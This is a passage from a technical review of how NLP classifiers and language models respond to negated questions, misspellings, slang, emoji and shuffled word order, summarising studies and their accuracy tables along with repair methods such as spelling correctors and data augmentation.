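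The models' average accuracy was 52.3 per cent with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 33.6 per cent with "not correct" or "not valid". For Claude Sonnet 4.6, replacing the prefix "in-" with "not" lowered accuracy from 78.5 to 17.5 per cent and raised the share of "yes" answers from 23.5 to 84.5 per cent. Of the five main negated forms, "Does it not follow that...?" had the lowest average accuracy, at 29.2 per cent, and the other four were between 49 and 58 per cent.

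These scores depend heavily on how the question is interpreted. English speakers often use "Is it not correct that...?" to invite agreement, so "yes" means that the statement is correct. Under that reading, Sonnet's score rises from 17.5 to 82.5 per cent. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity, and the result seems to reflect a different interpretation of the question more than a failure of logic. They also found that many models favour "yes" or "no" even when the question contains no negation. Only nine of the 29 models did better than chance both when "yes" was right and when "no" was right, and only ten did so on questions without negation. Classification prompts can avoid the ambiguity by using an affirmative question and keeping the negation in the text being tested.

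In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models open-ended questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which "Paris" is a good answer and "Madrid" a wrong one. They negated questions on facts, logic and images from six sources, and counted only those that a model had answered correctly before negation. Eight models repeated their original answer in 37 per cent (Gemma 3 27B) to 71 per cent (Llama 3.1 8B) of these cases. The two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, did so in about 40 and 52 per cent.

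The model repeated its original answer more often when it was more confident in that answer, although knowing that Madrid is the capital should make it easier to exclude. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to mechanisms they found inside the models, mainly Gemma 3 12B. Negation weakens the components that retrieve "Madrid", strengthens those that promote city names in general, and activates others that promote a specific city such as "Paris". Nothing in this process uses "Madrid" to determine which answer to exclude. The model therefore repeats itself if the suppression is too weak for a strongly supported answer, or if the specific city being promoted is the original answer.

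In one retrieval component, negation cut the share of attention on the words that identify the answer, such as "Spain", from 36.3 to 8.6 per cent in successful cases, but only from 38.1 to 17.2 per cent in failures. When Yoon and colleagues strengthened the whole set of changes in failed cases, the model still gave the original answer 57.6 per cent of the time. Weak suppression therefore explains a good part of the failures, but probably not all.

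Their training method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training, exaggerates the change that negation already makes to the model's scores. Suppose the original question gives "Madrid" a score of 10 and "Paris" 6, and the negated question gives them 8 and 7 (invented figures). Negation has moved the scores by −2 and +1, which is the right direction, but "Madrid" still leads. The method multiplies this change by the smallest factor that puts an alternative ahead by a set share of the original lead. If that share is one half, "Paris" must lead by 2, which takes a factor of 2 and gives target scores of 6 and 8. If "Madrid" had started at 13 and the changes were the same, the required lead and the factor would both be 3.5. Training then moves the model towards the target scores and penalises changes in its answers to ordinary questions.

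Yoon and colleagues trained only one model, Gemma 3 12B, on one of their six fact datasets. After training, the share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58.1 to 96.6 per cent on that dataset and from 46.9 to 85.0 per cent on the other five. More than 97 per cent of the new answers were still of the right type. The average score on four general benchmarks fell from 78.0 to 77.7. Ordinary fine-tuning on alternative answers changed about as many answers, but the model kept giving the same few replies. Two other methods, which penalise the original answer more directly, often produced replies of the wrong type.

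These results all concern question answering, where a model must find a replacement among countless possible answers. A sentiment or NLI classifier has only two or three labels, and the negation is usually in the text rather than in the question, so the repetition rates don't predict its error rate. A tester can easily check the link with confidence in a classifier, though, by sorting the pairs in which negation changes the correct label by the classifier's confidence in the version without negation, then comparing failure rates at the top and bottom of the list. If the most confident cases fail most often, a rule that sends only low-confidence texts to a human reviewer will miss many of the errors that negation causes.

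## Testing misspelling and informal text

Misspelling can deprive a classifier of words it needs, whereas negation leaves them all in the sentence. A language model has a fixed vocabulary of words and word pieces, which usually doesn't include the misspelled word. Emoji can be lost for the same reason. Slang and filler words such as "tbh" usually reach the model intact, but they may not have appeared in the training data for its task.

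### What a typo does to the input

A tokenizer divides text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up a learned list of numbers for each token. Common words have their own tokens. BERT's tokenizer splits any other string by taking the longest vocabulary entry that matches its beginning, then repeating this on the remainder until it reaches the end.

*Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto et al., 2020) gives an example from a film review: "a subject like this should inspire reaction in its audience; the pianist does not." If the writer mistypes "inspire" as "inspird", the tokenizer splits it into "ins", "pi" and "rd". These pieces appear in many unrelated words in BERT's training data but rarely, if ever, in this order, so their vectors carry little of the meaning of "inspire". BERT must then infer the verb from the rest of the sentence. In a short review, the misspelled word may be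 the only one that expresses an opinion.

Other typos do less damage. "Robustnesss" becomes "robust", "ness" and "s", which keeps the root word intact. A typo can also produce a token that the model rarely saw in training. In an example from *LiteToken* (2026), "assembly" is a single token, but "asssembly" splits into "ass" and the rare token "sembly".

Some tokenizers replace any character missing from their vocabulary with an unknown symbol. This loses more information than splitting does, because every missing character becomes the same symbol and the model cannot distinguish them.

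Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, counted how many tokens an edit changes in five tokenizer families. Replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, while deleting a word changed 1.0 to 1.7. They also report that at a rate of 10 per cent, character noise changes 6 to 10 times as many tokens as word deletion, but most of that gap comes from the number of edits. In 100 five-letter words, a 10 per cent rate means 50 character edits but only 10 word deletions.

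The damage depends on more than the number of changed tokens. Tao and colleagues compared word edits with character edits that changed the same number of tokens, and the word edits shifted a model's representation of the sentence about three times as far. Unusual token splits alone can also be fairly harmless. In *Broken Tokens?* (2025), Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct scored 74.2 per cent on a Chinese knowledge test when the text was split into single characters, against 77.8 per cent with the normal split. That text was still spelled correctly, though, and a Chinese character carries more meaning than an English letter, so a misspelled English word is probably harder for a model to recover.

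### Choosing the noise

A tester must decide which edits to make, in which words, how many, and whether to pick them at random or search for the most harmful ones. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, searched for harmful edits. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, imitated ordinary typing. The table compares their choices with those of the other two groups.

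| Test | Edits | Words | Amount | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruthi and colleagues | swap, deletion, insertion or neighbouring key, never the first or last letter | four letters or more, no function words | one or two per review | most harmful |
| Sun and colleagues | the same four, plus sound-alike and common misspellings | most informative, least informative or random | one to ten per sentence | most harmful typo for the word |
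| Zhao and colleagues | swap, deletion, insertion or neighbouring key | longer words more often, no numbers | 10, 40 or 70 per 100 words | random |
| Tao and colleagues | replacement by a random character | any | up to half of all characters | random |

A published typo rate means little without its unit, because the same rate adds much more noise when it is counted per letter than per word. At 10 typos per 100 words, about nine words in ten are still correct. If each letter has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, a five-letter word has a 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, chance of being correct, so about four such words in ten contain an error.

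The choice between random and harmful edits matters even more. Inserting one letter inside "beautiful" can produce about 200 different strings. If each had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of changing the classifier's answer, a random insertion would change it once in 200 attempts on average, but someone who tried all 200 strings would have a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰) of finding at least one that did. Real edits to a word are not independent, so the true gap is smaller. Testers can use random edits to estimate how often ordinary users will trigger an error, and deliberately chosen edits when someone, such as a spammer, has a reason to defeat the classifier.

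The errors added to test text also have to suit the writing system. People who write Japanese usually type the sounds in Roman letters, and software converts them to Japanese characters. Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, show that typing "sanak" instead of "sanka" (participation) makes this software produce a meaningless string. In their tests of 11 models, swapped and wrong keys consistently lowered accuracy, while choosing the wrong homophone did little harm. A test that only swapped characters in the converted text would not reproduce the more damaging errors.

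### One edit chosen to do harm

Pruthi and colleagues tried every allowed edit on each film review and counted a review as correct only if no edit made the classifier choose the wrong label. BERT scored 90.3 per cent on the unedited reviews, 45.8 per cent when the attacker could make one edit, and 24.6 per cent with two edits. The original labels remained valid after the edits, since people judged that 48 of 50 successfully attacked reviews still expressed the original sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unedited reviews.

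These are worst-case scores. When the attacker could only swap neighbouring letters, one swap lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.3 to 64.1 per cent. In CheckList's test of random swaps, which used different text, BERT failed only 5.2 per cent of the time.

A word-based BiLSTM resisted the attack better than BERT, and its accuracy fell from 79.2 to 58.6 per cent. The accuracy of a BiLSTM that processed words letter by letter fell from 70.3 to 32.6 per cent. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by the number of distinct inputs an attacker can create. A word-based classifier replaces nearly all 200 misspellings of "beautiful" with the same unknown symbol, so the attacker effectively gets one attempt. BERT and the letter-based classifier distinguish most of the misspellings from one another, which gives the attacker many more inputs to try.

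Their fix is a separate word recogniser that corrects the text before it reaches the classifier. The recogniser represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and how many times each letter appears in between. A BiLSTM then uses the whole sentence to predict the intended word. Since the recogniser ignores the order of the inner letters, swapping them cannot affect its output.

The recogniser had a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and Pruthi and colleagues tested three ways of handling words outside it: leaving the word as typed, passing it to a second recogniser trained on more reviews, or replacing it with the neutral word "a". The table compares these with an ordinary spelling checker and with two ways of training BERT on misspelled reviews. Figures are in per cent.

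| Repair | Words restored wrongly | BERT, no edit | One chosen edit | Two chosen edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Training on random misspellings | – | 90.2 | 41.0 | 15.8 |
| Training on harmful misspellings | – | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| Spelling checker (After the Deadline) | 11.2 | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Recogniser, unknown words unchanged | 10.2 | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
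| Recogniser with a second recogniser | 6.9 | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Recogniser, unknown words become "a" | 10.6 | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

The last version, which replaces every unknown word with "a", recovered about two thirds of the accuracy lost to a single edit, although it made more mistakes than the version with a second recogniser. Using the same replacement each time leaves the attacker fewer distinct inputs to try. When Pruthi and colleagues applied many different edits to one word, 11.3 per cent of the edits produced distinct inputs to the classifier with this version, compared with 14.7 per cent with the second recogniser and 30.3 per cent when unknown words stayed as typed.

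The recogniser was trained on the same four kinds of edit that the attacker used, so it may do worse on other misspellings. It also damages correct text. On a paraphrase-detection task, the "a" version altered correctly spelled names, which lowered BERT's accuracy on unedited text from 89.0 to 84.0 per cent. *CharBERT* (2020) also reports that the version that leaves unknown words unchanged significantly lowered BERT's score on clean text. A team whose texts contain many names or product codes should measure this loss of accuracy before putting any corrector in front of its classifier.

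### Which misspelled words matter

Sun and colleagues used the classifier's own gradients to find the words it relied on. For each word piece, the gradient measures how strongly a small change in the numbers representing it would affect the loss. They misspelled the word with the largest gradient, the word with the smallest or a random word, and repeated this up to ten times per sentence. The table gives BERT's percentage accuracy on SST-2's validation sentences.

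| Typos allowed | Most informative words | Least informative words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| 1 | 69.0 | 91.7 | 86.1 |
| 3 | 57.5 | 89.0 | 74.8 |
| 5 | 53.6 | 87.2 | 60.8 |
| 10 | 53.0 | 83.9 | 39.3 |

One typo in an informative word lowered the score by about 24 points, while one in an uninformative word lowered it by about one. Another table in the paper lists 70.3 instead of 69.0 for the same test. The scores in the first column stop falling because the program keeps returning to words it has already misspelled.

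The "random words" column overstates the effect of ordinary typos. The program apparently picked the word at random but then chose the most harmful of the typos it tried in that word. Purely random damage should not push accuracy down to 39.3 per cent, because guessing scores about 50 per cent on this task.

Typos did much less damage to a classifier based on older word vectors than to BERT. When Sun and colleagues gave it the reviews with one typo, its accuracy fell from 85.4 to 79.0 per cent. Among the kinds of typo, hitting a wrong key did the most harm and inserting a character did the least. Extra letters often leave the word's original pieces in place, as in "robustnesss".

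A quick reader can miss typos that mislead the classifier and notice ones that don't. The error in "ut's a charming and often affecting journey" is easy to see, but it did not change BERT's answer. Ten volunteers had three seconds to look for errors in each sentence. With one typo allowed, they spotted errors in about 16 of 100 sentences when the typo was in an informative word and in about 20 when it was in an uninformative one. With five allowed, the figures were 19 and 41, but the program stopped adding typos as soon as the prediction changed, so the sentences with misspelled informative words probably contained fewer typos.

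### Typos that resemble human typing

General models that came after BERT seem to handle misspellings better. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) reviews earlier comparisons and describes GPT-4 as the most resilient model tested, close to human readers. Zhao and colleagues test misspellings more systematically with MULTYPO, a program that imitates typing errors in 12 languages.

MULTYPO sets the number of errors by multiplying the number of words in a text by the chosen typo rate. It picks each word with a probability proportional to the square root of the word's length, because people make more typos in longer words. It never changes the first letter and is more likely to change letters near the end. About 15 per cent of the errors are insertions, and deletions, swaps and wrong keys make up about 28 per cent each. A wrong key is always immediately to the left or right of the correct one,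 and two letters are swapped only if they are typed with different hands. After each error, MULTYPO halves the word's chance of being picked again.

To test whether MULTYPO's errors look natural, Zhao and colleagues asked at least 15 people per language to judge 30 sentences, half with MULTYPO's errors and half with errors generated without regard to keyboard layout. In English, people judged an average of 10.0 of the 15 MULTYPO sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the others. People rated MULTYPO's errors significantly more natural in every language except Arabic. The errors looked less natural as the error rate rose, so results at 70 per cent reflect extreme damage to the text rather than careless typing.

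Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with about 1 to 13 billion parameters. Each prompt included three worked examples, and only the test items contained typos. On XNLI, a translated set of NLI pairs similar to those in MNLI, Qwen's accuracy barely changed at a 10 per cent typo rate, and OLMo's fell by less than 10 points even at 70 per cent. On school mathematics problems, Qwen's accuracy fell from about 40 per cent to about 27 per cent at the highest typo rate. They conclude that typos reduce accuracy less on NLI than on reasoning tasks.

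That conclusion depends on counting raw points. Gemma 3 4B, tested separately in four languages, scored as follows (in per cent):

| Typo rate | NLI | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55.8 | 53.8 |
| 40% | 49.3 | 42.7 |
| 70% | 43.2 | 38.8 |

Random guessing scores 33.3 per cent on NLI but almost nothing on mathematics problems that require a number. As the typo rate rose from 10 to 70 per cent, Gemma kept 44 per cent of its above-chance accuracy on NLI and 72 per cent on mathematics. By this measure, typos harmed Gemma more on NLI. The mathematics result may be too favourable because MULTYPO leaves numbers intact. When Zhao and colleagues used real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history at the 70 per cent rate, Gemma solved only 16.4 per cent of the mathematics problems, although some of those edits also changed a word's meaning.

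Larger models usually lost a smaller share of their score. At a 10 per cent typo rate, the average loss across all tasks fell from 9.9 per cent for the smallest Gemma model to 3.7 for the largest, and from 9.5 to 4.3 for OLMo. Qwen's smallest and largest models both lost 5.7 per cent. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised scores on clean text but did not reduce the points lost to typos, and sometimes increased them. Tuned models also had more points to lose because they started with higher scores. Adding worked examples to the prompt did not narrow the gap between scores on clean and misspelled text.

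Misspelling at the 10 per cent rate had little effect on English scores. Averaged over all tasks, Qwen's score fell by 5.6 per cent and OLMo's by 3.0 per cent, while Gemma's rose slightly. In Russian, however, Gemma's score fell by 11.9 per cent. A team that serves several languages therefore needs a separate spelling test for each.

### Slang, emoji and filler words

In *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*, Aluguvelly (2026) tested changes that writers make on purpose. One version of each validation set used slang, such as "gonna" for "going to" and "homie" for "friend". Another replaced words such as "man" and "running" with emoji, about three per SNLI pair. A third added one of nine filler expressions, including "no cap", "deadass" and "tbh", to the end of the hypothesis, so that "Boys play football" became "Boys play football deadass". A final version combined all these changes. The table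 gives accuracy in per cent for two fine-tuned encoders, which differ about 25-fold in size, and for GPT-4o-mini, a small general model prompted zero-shot.

| Classifier | Dataset | Unedited | Slang | Emoji | Filler | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-small | SNLI | 89.07 | 87.97 | 80.93 | 80.19 | 75.88 |
| RoBERTa-large | SNLI | 93.12 | 92.80 | 85.12 | 89.77 | 82.14 |
| GPT-4o-mini | SNLI | 87.90 | 87.33 | 83.01 | 86.26 | 81.59 |
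| ELECTRA-small | MNLI | 81.51 | 80.83 | 80.97 | 75.54 | 76.11 |
| RoBERTa-large | MNLI | 90.55 | 90.06 | 89.80 | 87.57 | 87.99 |
| GPT-4o-mini | MNLI | 82.55 | 82.55 | 82.36 | 81.85 | 81.53 |

Slang had little effect because ELECTRA's tokenizer could represent all of it. Emoji lowered every classifier's accuracy by 5 to 8 points on SNLI but had almost no effect on MNLI. All three classifiers showed this pattern, so it probably comes from the test rather than the classifiers. The emoji stood for people, animals and activities, which suits SNLI's photo captions, but they may have replaced few words in MNLI's government documents and telephone conversations.

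ELECTRA's vocabulary contains none of the emoji, so its tokenizer replaced them with unknown symbols. At least one appeared in 93.6 per cent of the SNLI pairs with emoji, and the average pair had 2.9. For "A man selling donuts", the model received an unknown symbol followed by "selling donuts". RoBERTa's tokenizer breaks unfamiliar characters into bytes and never produces an unknown symbol, but RoBERTa lost just as much accuracy. The emoji raised its average number of tokens per word from 1.15 to 1.35, and fine-tuning on SNLI had not trained it on these fragments. A tester can count unknown symbols and tokens per word in a sample of real traffic within minutes, without any labels.

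The filler words caused no unknown symbols and little extra splitting. Aluguvelly attributes their effect to unfamiliarity, because the model could not learn from its training data that a word like "deadass" can be irrelevant to the label. With fillers, ELECTRA labelled 14 per cent of entailed pairs as contradictions, compared with 4 per cent with emoji. The filler "no cap" may be partly responsible, because "no" is typical of contradictions in SNLI and models can use it as a shortcut to that label. "No cap" should appear in about one pair in nine. Scoring each filler separately would show how much "no cap" contributed.

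Aluguvelly compared two fixes, cleaning and augmentation. Cleaning reverses the changes before the text reaches the tokenizer by turning emoji back into words, expanding slang and deleting fillers. For augmentation, Aluguvelly added altered copies of about half the training examples to the training set. The table gives accuracy on SNLI in per cent.

| Classifier | Repair | Unedited | Slang | Emoji | Filler | All three |
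|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-small | none | 89.07 | 87.97 | 80.93 | 80.19 | 75.88 |
| ELECTRA-small | cleaning | 89.05 | 88.93 | 88.71 | 82.36 | 84.43 |
| ELECTRA-small | augmentation | 89.41 | 89.05 | 84.67 | 89.44 | 84.50 |
| ELECTRA-small | both | 89.24 | 89.13 | 88.96 | 89.26 | 88.93 |
| RoBERTa-large | none | 93.12 | 92.80 | 85.12 | 89.77 | 82.14 |
| RoBERTa-large | cleaning | 92.97 | 92.98 | 92.70 | 90.63 | 91.02 |
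| RoBERTa-large | augmentation | 92.94 | 92.91 | 92.74 | 92.91 | 92.78 |
| RoBERTa-large | both | 93.00 | 92.96 | 92.87 | 92.89 | 92.88 |

For ELECTRA, cleaning recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to emoji, and augmentation recovered all the accuracy lost to fillers. Together they raised its accuracy on the fully informal text from 75.88 to 88.93 per cent, almost its score on clean text. On MNLI, they raised it from 76.11 to 82.12 per cent.

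On SNLI, cleaning repaired emoji failures better than augmentation for ELECTRA, but the two worked equally well for RoBERTa, so these results only partly support Aluguvelly's conclusion that cleaning is better in general. The difference is consistent with how the models tokenize emoji. ELECTRA receives them all as the same symbol, so training cannot teach it to tell them apart, whereas RoBERTa receives each one as a sequence of bytes whose meaning it can learn.

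The evidence that cleaning fails on fillers is weaker. Aluguvelly reports that the filter removed every filler on its list. If it had removed every filler in the test, the pairs would have returned to their original wording and ELECTRA should have scored about 89 per cent, not 82.36. So the list probably missed many fillers, or the filter left other changes behind. A complete list might have worked as well as augmentation. Augmentation might still work better on new expressions, but this experiment didn't test that, because the training copies used the same nine fillers as the test.

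The combined result is therefore the best case, because both repairs used the same word lists as the test's replacements, and real writers use emoji and slang that no list covers. The original losses are also probably larger than a deployed classifier would have, because the test made every possible replacement and few writers would do that.

Augmentation also made training less stable. RoBERTa-large ended at 33.82 per cent accuracy, no better than guessing, until Aluguvelly added a warm-up period that gradually increases the size of the training steps. Teams that add noisy examples to a training setup designed for clean text should check for this failure.

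### Models that take bytes or characters

A model can avoid word pieces by treating each character, or each byte of the stored text, as a token. A wrong letter then changes only one token. Tao and colleagues gave the character-level model CANINE and three ordinary encoders the same further training, then tested how well they judged the similarity of two sentences. With 10 per cent of the characters replaced at random, CANINE kept 70 per cent of its score and the others kept 49 to 55 per cent. All four kept 85 to 90 per cent when 10 per cent of the words were missing, so CANINE's advantage was specific to character errors.

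The four models also differed in their pretraining. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) removed that difference in *TokSuite* by training 14 models of about a billion parameters that were identical apart from the tokenizer. They tested the models on simple multiple-choice completions such as "The capital of France is", with misspellings and other changes written by native speakers. The table shows the share of accuracy lost on English questions, in per cent.

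| Tokenizer | Spelling errors | Typos, scanning errors and similar noise |
|---|---|---|
| ByT5 (bytes) | 4 | 14 |
| Comma (word pieces) | 5 | 11 |
| TokenMonster (word pieces) | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-2 (word pieces) | 7 | 14 |
| Llama 3.2 (word pieces) | 11 | 15 |
| Average of all 14 | 11 | 15 |

Byte-level input helped with spelling errors but barely with the wider category of noise, and some word-piece tokenizers did as well or better. The English set started from only 40 questions, so differences of a few points are not reliable. The questions also tested general knowledge rather than sentiment or NLI.

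Working in bytes makes the input much longer. In the multilingual training data that Altıntaş and colleagues used, 100 billion tokens covered about 100 gigabytes of text with ByT5's tokenizer and 471 with Gemma 2's, so the byte-level model needed nearly five times as many tokens for the same text. A standard model compares every token with every other, and the computation this takes grows with the square of the length, so it increases about 22 times. Byte inputs also reach length limits sooner. Aluguvelly's encoders accepted up to 128 tokens, which is enough for most NLI pairs when the text is split into word pieces but for only about 25 English words when it is split into bytes.

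Character-level input also doesn't protect a model against someone who searches for harmful typos, as the attack on the letter-based BiLSTM showed. For a team that already has a working encoder, a spelling corrector is the easier first experiment because it requires no new pretraining and the team can compare accuracy with and without it on the same texts.

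## Testing word order by shuffling and deleting words

A shuffled sentence often has no right label, so an unchanged answer is usually a bad sign in a shuffling test, though it is a good sign in a spelling test. A classifier that still gives most shuffled sentence pairs the correct labels for the original pairs is probably judging by which words occur, not how they combine.

The warning is weaker when a reader could put the words back in order. "Restaurant the in dinner ate We" has one sensible reading, so choosing a label for it isn't guesswork. "Paid doctor the actor the" could mean that the doctor paid the actor or that the actor paid the doctor, so sentences like it make a better test.

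### Shuffling words and short runs of words

Pham and colleagues split a sentence at the spaces, cut it into runs of one, two or three words, and put the runs in random order. They left the final punctuation mark in place and reshuffled if the result matched the original. In a separate test they swapped two random nouns, which usually keeps the sentence grammatical. The table shows these edits applied to a question from Quora.

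| Edit | Result | What survives besides the words |
|---|---|---|
| None | How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer? | everything |
| Runs of three | lung cancer marijuana give you How can smoking? | about two thirds of neighbouring pairs |
| Runs of two | smoking marijuana lung cancer give you How can? | about half of neighbouring pairs |
| Single words | marijuana can cancer How you smoking give lung? | a few pairs, by chance |
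| Two nouns swapped | How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana? | the grammar |

Every version has the same words, so the sentence keeps its length, its negation words and its overlap with the other sentence of a pair. The best-known shortcuts in NLI data therefore remain available after all four edits. Shuffling longer runs of words also keeps more phrases intact. For example, "not good" stays together about half the time with runs of two and two thirds of the time with runs of three. If accuracy falls sharply when single words are shuffled but barely when runs of three are shuffled, the classifier probably relies on short phrases and makes little use of the order of larger parts.

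### One accepted order in a hundred

Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on MNLI and then made 100 shuffled versions of each test pair, reordering both sentences so that no word kept its original position. They left out pairs in which either sentence had five words or fewer, because such short sentences have too few of these orders. This reduced one MNLI validation set from 9,815 pairs to 6,655. RoBERTa's accuracy in normal order was 90.6 per cent. For 98.7 per cent of the pairs, it gave the correct label to at least one of the 100 shuffled versions.

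That measure is so generous that a program picking one of the three labels at random would score 100 per cent. Its chance of missing the right label 100 times in a row is (2/3)¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero. Finding the accepted version also requires knowing the right label in advance, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge. Their stricter measures are more informative. The table compares RoBERTa with a random guesser and with an imaginary classifier that is equally accurate in normal order but ignores word order. Figures are in per cent.

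| Measure | RoBERTa | Random guesser | Ignores order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with at least one version labelled correctly | 98.7 | 100 | 90.6 |
| Pairs with more than a third of versions labelled correctly | 79.4 | nearly 50 | 90.6 |
| Versions labelled correctly, for pairs it got right in normal order | 70.7 | 33.3 | 100 |
| Versions labelled correctly, for pairs it got wrong in normal order but right at least once when shuffled | 38.3 | 33.3 | 0 |

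The last two rows imply that RoBERTa labels about 67 per cent of all the shuffled pairs correctly, which gives a retained performance (R) of about 59 per cent. That is far too high for text with no clear meaning, but order still affects RoBERTa's answers, which change on about three in ten shuffled versions of the pairs it had right. Older networks were less sensitive to order, and InferSent kept the right label on 84.2 per cent of such versions.

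RoBERTa was usually confident when it labelled shuffled text correctly, so it was not simply guessing. The transformer models were correct more often when more pairs of neighbouring words stayed together by chance, but they still gave the correct label to 66 per cent of the shuffled versions in the group with the fewest such pairs, so they did not depend on those pairs alone.

The comparison with humans is less convincing. Sinha and colleagues gave 200 shuffled MNLI pairs to two NLI experts, who labelled 58 and 38 per cent correctly. RoBERTa had labelled all 200 correctly, but only because the researchers chose shuffled versions that it got right. It had got half of the pairs wrong in normal order. On the other half, the experts scored 65 and 41 per cent, while RoBERTa averages 71 per cent over all shuffled versions of pairs that it labels correctly in normal order. The margin of error for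 100 pairs is about ten points, so the better expert may have done about as well as RoBERTa. The experts may also have had an easier selection, since RoBERTa could label every version they saw.

A training experiment gives better evidence about MNLI. Sinha and colleagues shuffled the words in every sentence of the MNLI training set, fine-tuned RoBERTa on it and tested the model on normal text. It scored 87.7 per cent, about three points below a model trained on normal word order. Normal word order in the training data therefore adds very little to the score on MNLI's own test items.

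### Tasks that need word order and tasks that do not

Pham and colleagues tested their edits on several GLUE tasks with BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. For each task, they kept only items the classifier labelled correctly, balanced the two labels, and edited one sentence per item. Accuracy before the edits is therefore 100 per cent, and guessing would score 50 per cent. The table gives the three encoders' average accuracy after each edit.

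| Task | Single words | Runs of two | Runs of three | Two nouns swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA: is the sentence grammatical? | 50.7 | 54.0 | 56.4 | 71.8 |
| RTE: does the premise entail the hypothesis? | 75.7 | 81.9 | 85.2 | 85.9 |
| QQP: do two questions ask the same thing? | 83.2 | 88.0 | 89.0 | 86.9 |
| MRPC: do two sentences mean the same? | 83.9 | 87.1 | 89.4 | 96.5 |
| SST-2: is the review positive? | 84.0 | 88.4 | 90.6 | 97.8 |
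| QNLI: does a text answer the question? | 89.4 | 93.9 | 95.3 | 94.3 |

CoLA's 50.7 per cent is the best result in the table. Half of the original sentences were grammatical, and the encoders correctly classified nearly all of the shuffled ones as ungrammatical. So encoders of the same kind can detect scrambled text when their training rewards it, and training on the other tasks evidently rewards it less.

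Whether the noun swaps are further evidence of insensitivity to word order, as Pham and colleagues claim, depends on the task. Exchanging two nouns in a film review seldom turns praise into criticism, so keeping 97.8 per cent of the SST-2 labels is mostly correct. The 96.5 per cent on MRPC is more worrying, because swapping the nouns in one sentence of a pair often stops it meaning the same as the other.

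Pham and colleagues found part of the reason shuffling did so little harm on QNLI. A model like RoBERTa contains 144 attention heads, components that each control how strongly one word draws on another. Fifteen of these heads linked similar words in the question and the answer text, such as "manage" and "managed", regardless of their position, and this matching works equally well on a shuffled question. Switching off all fifteen lowered accuracy on unshuffled items from 100 to 75.5 per cent, while switching off fifteen random heads lowered it only to 97.0.

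### Pretraining on shuffled text

An encoder is normally trained on text in its original word order during both pretraining and fine-tuning. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) removed that order from pretraining. They shuffled the words within each sentence of text from books and Wikipedia, pretrained RoBERTa from scratch on the result, and then fine-tuned it on ordinary task data.

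They also trained a version without position embeddings. RoBERTa takes in all tokens at once, so it learns a list of numbers for each position and adds it to the token there. Without these position embeddings, the model has no information about word order. The table gives accuracy in per cent. PAWS consists of sentence pairs that share most of their words, and the task is to decide whether the two sentences in each pair mean the same thing.

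| Pretraining | MNLI | SST-2 | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 86.1 | 93.8 | 94.5 |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 82.6 | 90.4 | 89.7 |
| Normal text, no position embeddings | 63.4 | 83.2 | 57.2 |
| No pretraining | 65.7 | 82.0 | 56.6 |

Shuffling the pretraining text lowered scores on these tasks by only three to five points. Sinha and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps mainly by teaching models which words tend to occur together. Scores fell this little even though the model pretrained on shuffled text had failed to learn a good deal of grammar. Before fine-tuning, it chose correctly between the singular and plural forms of a verb 59.0 per cent of the time in one test, compared with 91.2 per cent for the normal model and 50 per cent for guessing.

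The model in the third row, which had no position embeddings, did no better than one without pretraining. This is puzzling, because removing the embeddings should do little harm if pretraining does not need normal word order. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*. The earlier researchers had shuffled whole words before the tokenizer split them into pieces. The pieces of a long word therefore stayed together in the right order, and a model could learn from them that neighbouring positions belong together. Short sentences also keep some of their original word pairs by chance. Even after shuffling the pieces themselves, Ravishankar and colleagues found faint traces of order, because some words are more common in short sentences than in long ones.

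They then tested whether the shuffled model represents word position. They gave it normal sentences and trained a simple classifier to predict, from the model's internal representations of two words, which word came first. With 10,000 training examples, the classifier was right 71.8 per cent of the time for the shuffled model, 80.4 per cent for the normal model and 50.2 per cent for the model without position embeddings. The shuffled model's representations therefore contain information about the order of its input. This doesn't show that the model distinguishes normal English word order from other orders, and the verb test suggests that it often doesn't.

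Pretraining on shuffled text lowered scores by 3.3 points on average on GLUE but by 8.1 points on six harder tasks. In one of these, the model must identify who "he" is in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", which depends on who did the explaining. A small drop on MNLI or SST-2 is therefore weak evidence about how well an encoder can use word order, because those datasets seldom require it.

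### Deleting nouns and verbs

Deleting words removes information that shuffling keeps. A program tags each word with its part of speech, then deletes all words with one or more of those tags. Without its nouns, "Two dogs are running through a field" becomes "Two are running through a". Keeping only the nouns and verbs gives "dogs are running field". In other sentences, this second edit also deletes words such as "not" and "no".

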